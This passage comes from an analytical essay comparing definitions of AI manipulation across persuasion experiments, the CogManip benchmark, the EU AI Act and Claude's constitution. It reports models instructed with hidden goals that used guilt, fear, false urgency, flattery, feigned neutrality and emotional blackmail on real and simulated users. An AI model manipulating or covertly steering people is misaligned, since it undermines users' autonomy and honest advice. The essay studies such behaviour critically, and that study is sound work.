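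Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again. People who had started on the opposite side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The others counted as more convinced if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The researchers also measured behaviour by asking participants to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and then to risk or give up some of their bonus, for example by donating to a campaign group. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

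The table gives the percentage of participants who did each thing.

| | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: became more convinced | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: became more convinced | 17 | 42 | 49 |
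| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: became more convinced | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The model had its largest effects on the financial choices. In the health studies, the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at making people more convinced. This may be because those cards contained unusually effective reviews, or because the model's safety training made it repetitive on medical subjects. The differences in donations, requests for an adviser and health-related spending were not statistically significant. Results also varied by country. Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced about policy and health, but more likely to sign, seek advice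 or spend money.

To measure how often the model behaved manipulatively, the researchers had another language model check its replies in the policy studies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one of these appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only a goal. Yet the model changed people's minds about policy almost equally often in both conditions.

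Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, whereas maligning others and casting doubt on people's surroundings were correlated with more change in belief. These correlations don't establish that the tactics hardly work, because the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

Another explanation, on the hidden-influence view, is that both versions were manipulating people all along. Each had a covert goal, like the stealth assistant that argued about basic income. After talking about policy, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The average was 3.7 for the version with only a goal and 3.5 for the version told to manipulate. Many people apparently didn't realise they were talking to an advocate. Susser and colleagues could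 therefore count nearly every conversation of this kind as manipulation, including those in which the scoring program found nothing.

Akbulut and colleagues call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. The comparison with cards doesn't isolate hidden influence, which would require another group whose chatbot said which side it was on.

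The eight tactics match the definition only partly. An appeal to guilt means making someone feel that they have acted wrongly or would do so by failing to act. The guilt need not be hidden or excessive, so the tactic would include Barnhill's example of a father who tells his daughter that she ought to return the money she embezzled. An appeal to fear, by contrast, counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, which is much closer to Noggle's idea of an unfitting emotion. Persistence isn't on the list, so a chatbot that asked for a donation in every message would not be counted unless it added something like guilt or false urgency. A chatbot that calmly misquoted the cost of a policy would not be counted either, although misrepresenting information is part of the definition.

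It also isn't always clear whether a reply contains a tactic. The scoring program was right about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult ones. On a small sample of these, experts agreed with the program slightly more often than chance would predict, and with lay raters no more often than chance. If experts and laypeople disagree this much about whether an open remark is an appeal to guilt, we can't work out whose judgement the program should follow by training a better one.

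### Fifteen strategies and a hidden goal

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as a strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses people's rational deliberation and directs them towards the manipulator's goals. This combines Susser and colleagues' condition with Wood's. Taken literally, it excludes the case of the friends who secretly planted accurate articles about calories, because the woman reasoned well about them.

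The benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, has 1,000 scenarios in five categories: emotional support, decisions near legal or moral boundaries, civic questions, shopping and life planning. In each scenario, one of 13 models advises a simulated user for four turns. GPT-4o plays the user, and a version of it also acts as judge. The judge reads each reply and the private reasoning the model writes before it, then scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of fifteen strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

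DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 averaged above 30, significantly more than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was among the most capable models, so ability alone doesn't explain the ranking. The most frequent strategies were excessive flattery and empathy, pretending to share the user's goals, and pretending to be neutral. In 13,000 conversations, no model flatly denied what the user remembered or defended an error after the user had pointed it out.

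These scores don't show how often the models manipulate people on their own. Under the standard prompt, each model is a "dialogue-guiding AI" that has a hidden target and a description of the user's vulnerabilities, and it must not mention the target. A model that obeys will usually seem more neutral than it is, so the scores for two of the three most frequent strategies may largely reflect how well the models followed instructions. The judge's instructions also push scores up, because they allow even one extra empathetic sentence to count and discourage giving zeros lightly. After the researchers adjusted for individual raters' habits, the judge's totals correlated moderately (0.46) with those of human annotators on 1,680 conversations.

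Yue and colleagues also had the judge rate how well each simulated user kept their independent judgement. Users kept much less of it with models that had higher manipulation scores, and emotional blackmail had the strongest association with this loss. The result is weak evidence about real people, because the same judge gave both ratings and the simulated users had instructions to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time when the model targeted a weakness.

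When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point, but its scores for vagueness and feigned neutrality rose. They suggest that the model was merely being cautious. That seems likely, but if so, the scoring rules do not reliably distinguish caution from manipulation.

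The rules for emotional blackmail cover pressing the user through guilt or moral burden, such as by implying that refusing will hurt their family. They don't require the guilt trip to be covert. The conversations as a whole are covert because the model has a hidden target, so a defender of the covert-influence definition could say that every guilt trip in this benchmark is covert too. But the judge would have to give the same points to a model that announced its target first. Repetition alone doesn't match any of the fifteen strategies, and four turns leave little room for nagging.

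The table compares the three definitions and how they treat open pressure.

| | Bengio and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must something be hidden? | Yes, though nobody has to hide it | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Must it impair reasoning? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it succeed? | Yes | No | Not clear |
| Open guilt trip, by the definition | Not manipulation, if the target understands it | Manipulation, if it gets around reasoning | Not manipulation |
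| Open guilt trip, by the scoring | No scoring rules | Counted | Counted |
| Open nagging, by the definition | Not manipulation, if the target understands it | Manipulation, if it gets around reasoning | Not manipulation |
| Open nagging, by the scoring | No scoring rules | Not counted | Not counted |

A similar mismatch affected the design of the disclosure experiment by Smith and colleagues. They define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, which combines covert influence with covert intent. In a preliminary study with twelve people, their chatbot was so blatant that participants often noticed the steering, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. They still describe the blatant version as manipulative. Most people would agree, but by the researchers' own definition the chatbot at most attempted to manipulate anyone who recognised what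 it was doing.

### The European prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some manipulation by AI outright. Its conditions are roughly these:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
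3. It does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
4. This causes them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".
5. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a lender designs its chatbot to tell Marta, falsely, that an offer ends in ten minutes. She takes out a loan she would otherwise have refused, can't repay it, and loses her home. All five conditions seem to hold. If the deadline is real and the chatbot only reports it, the first condition fails. If she would have taken the loan anyway, the fourth fails. If she repays it the next day and loses five euros, the fifth fails, although the lender deceived her just as much.

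Two of these conditions overlap with Goodin's test. Deception is one way to meet the first, and the fourth is almost the same as the but-for reading of his question about the putative will. The article therefore has the same problem with cases like the voter whom a storm would have kept at home. If Marta's sister would have talked her into the same loan that evening, the lender could argue that its lie made no difference. The law is broader than Goodin's test in one way, because it covers techniques other than deception, but it is much narrower overall because it requires significant harm, which Goodin never did. A friendly lie that gets someone to drink water instead of a martini counts as manipulation under his test but falls far short of the legal definition.

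The Act doesn't define "manipulative", so the first condition relies partly on the concept that philosophers disagree about. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the final text, proposed explaining "purposefully manipulative" in terms of incentives, intent and covertness. The paper treats intent as what separates a systematic pattern from chance, and holds that a system can have intent without reasoning as a person does. It treats covertness more cautiously, as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

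The final Act doesn't make covertness essential either. Recital 29, the part of the preamble that explains the prohibition, also mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. Susser and colleagues would call such techniques coercion rather than manipulation. If a gambling company openly used its app to keep offering free bets to someone it knew was an addict, the app could meet the first condition even if she understood what the company was doing. Guilt trips and persistence could also qualify, but only if they were very hard to resist and did serious damage.

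In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. It accepts that a system may have learned such techniques in training without anyone intending it. This partly avoids the problem of finding a human manipulator, and means that a company can't escape responsibility just because nobody there devised the technique.

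Akbulut and colleagues say that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That is true of the fifth condition, but the first and third concern how the system influences people. The distinction affects what an evaluation can prove. Akbulut and colleagues' financial studies suggest that a chatbot can get people to make choices they would not otherwise have made, which bears on the fourth condition. The researchers could not ethically have tested the fifth, since that would have meant seriously harming participants.

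### A disclosure test for Claude

Some developers also give their models rules about manipulation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 includes a disclosure test. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable telling them about, or that would upset them if they found out. This test closely resembles Dowding and Oprea's, which is based on the influencer's embarrassment and the target's resentment.

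Used as a warning sign, the test avoids some objections to defining manipulation as covert influence. It doesn't require full understanding, and it applies before anyone has changed their mind. It would flag the hidden goals in both evaluations above, because someone who thought she was getting balanced advice would probably be annoyed to learn otherwise. It also covers some open pressure, since users may resent a companion app that begs them to stay even though the begging isn't hidden.

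The disclosure test is less reliable when the target wouldn't mind the influence. A man who asks whether to lend his brother money may like a flattering answer, and still like it after he learns that the model tends to agree with people. Besides this test, the constitution rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Those rules are closer to Rudinow's and Noggle's accounts than to Goodin's or Ware's, and they apply whether or not the user can see what the model is doing.
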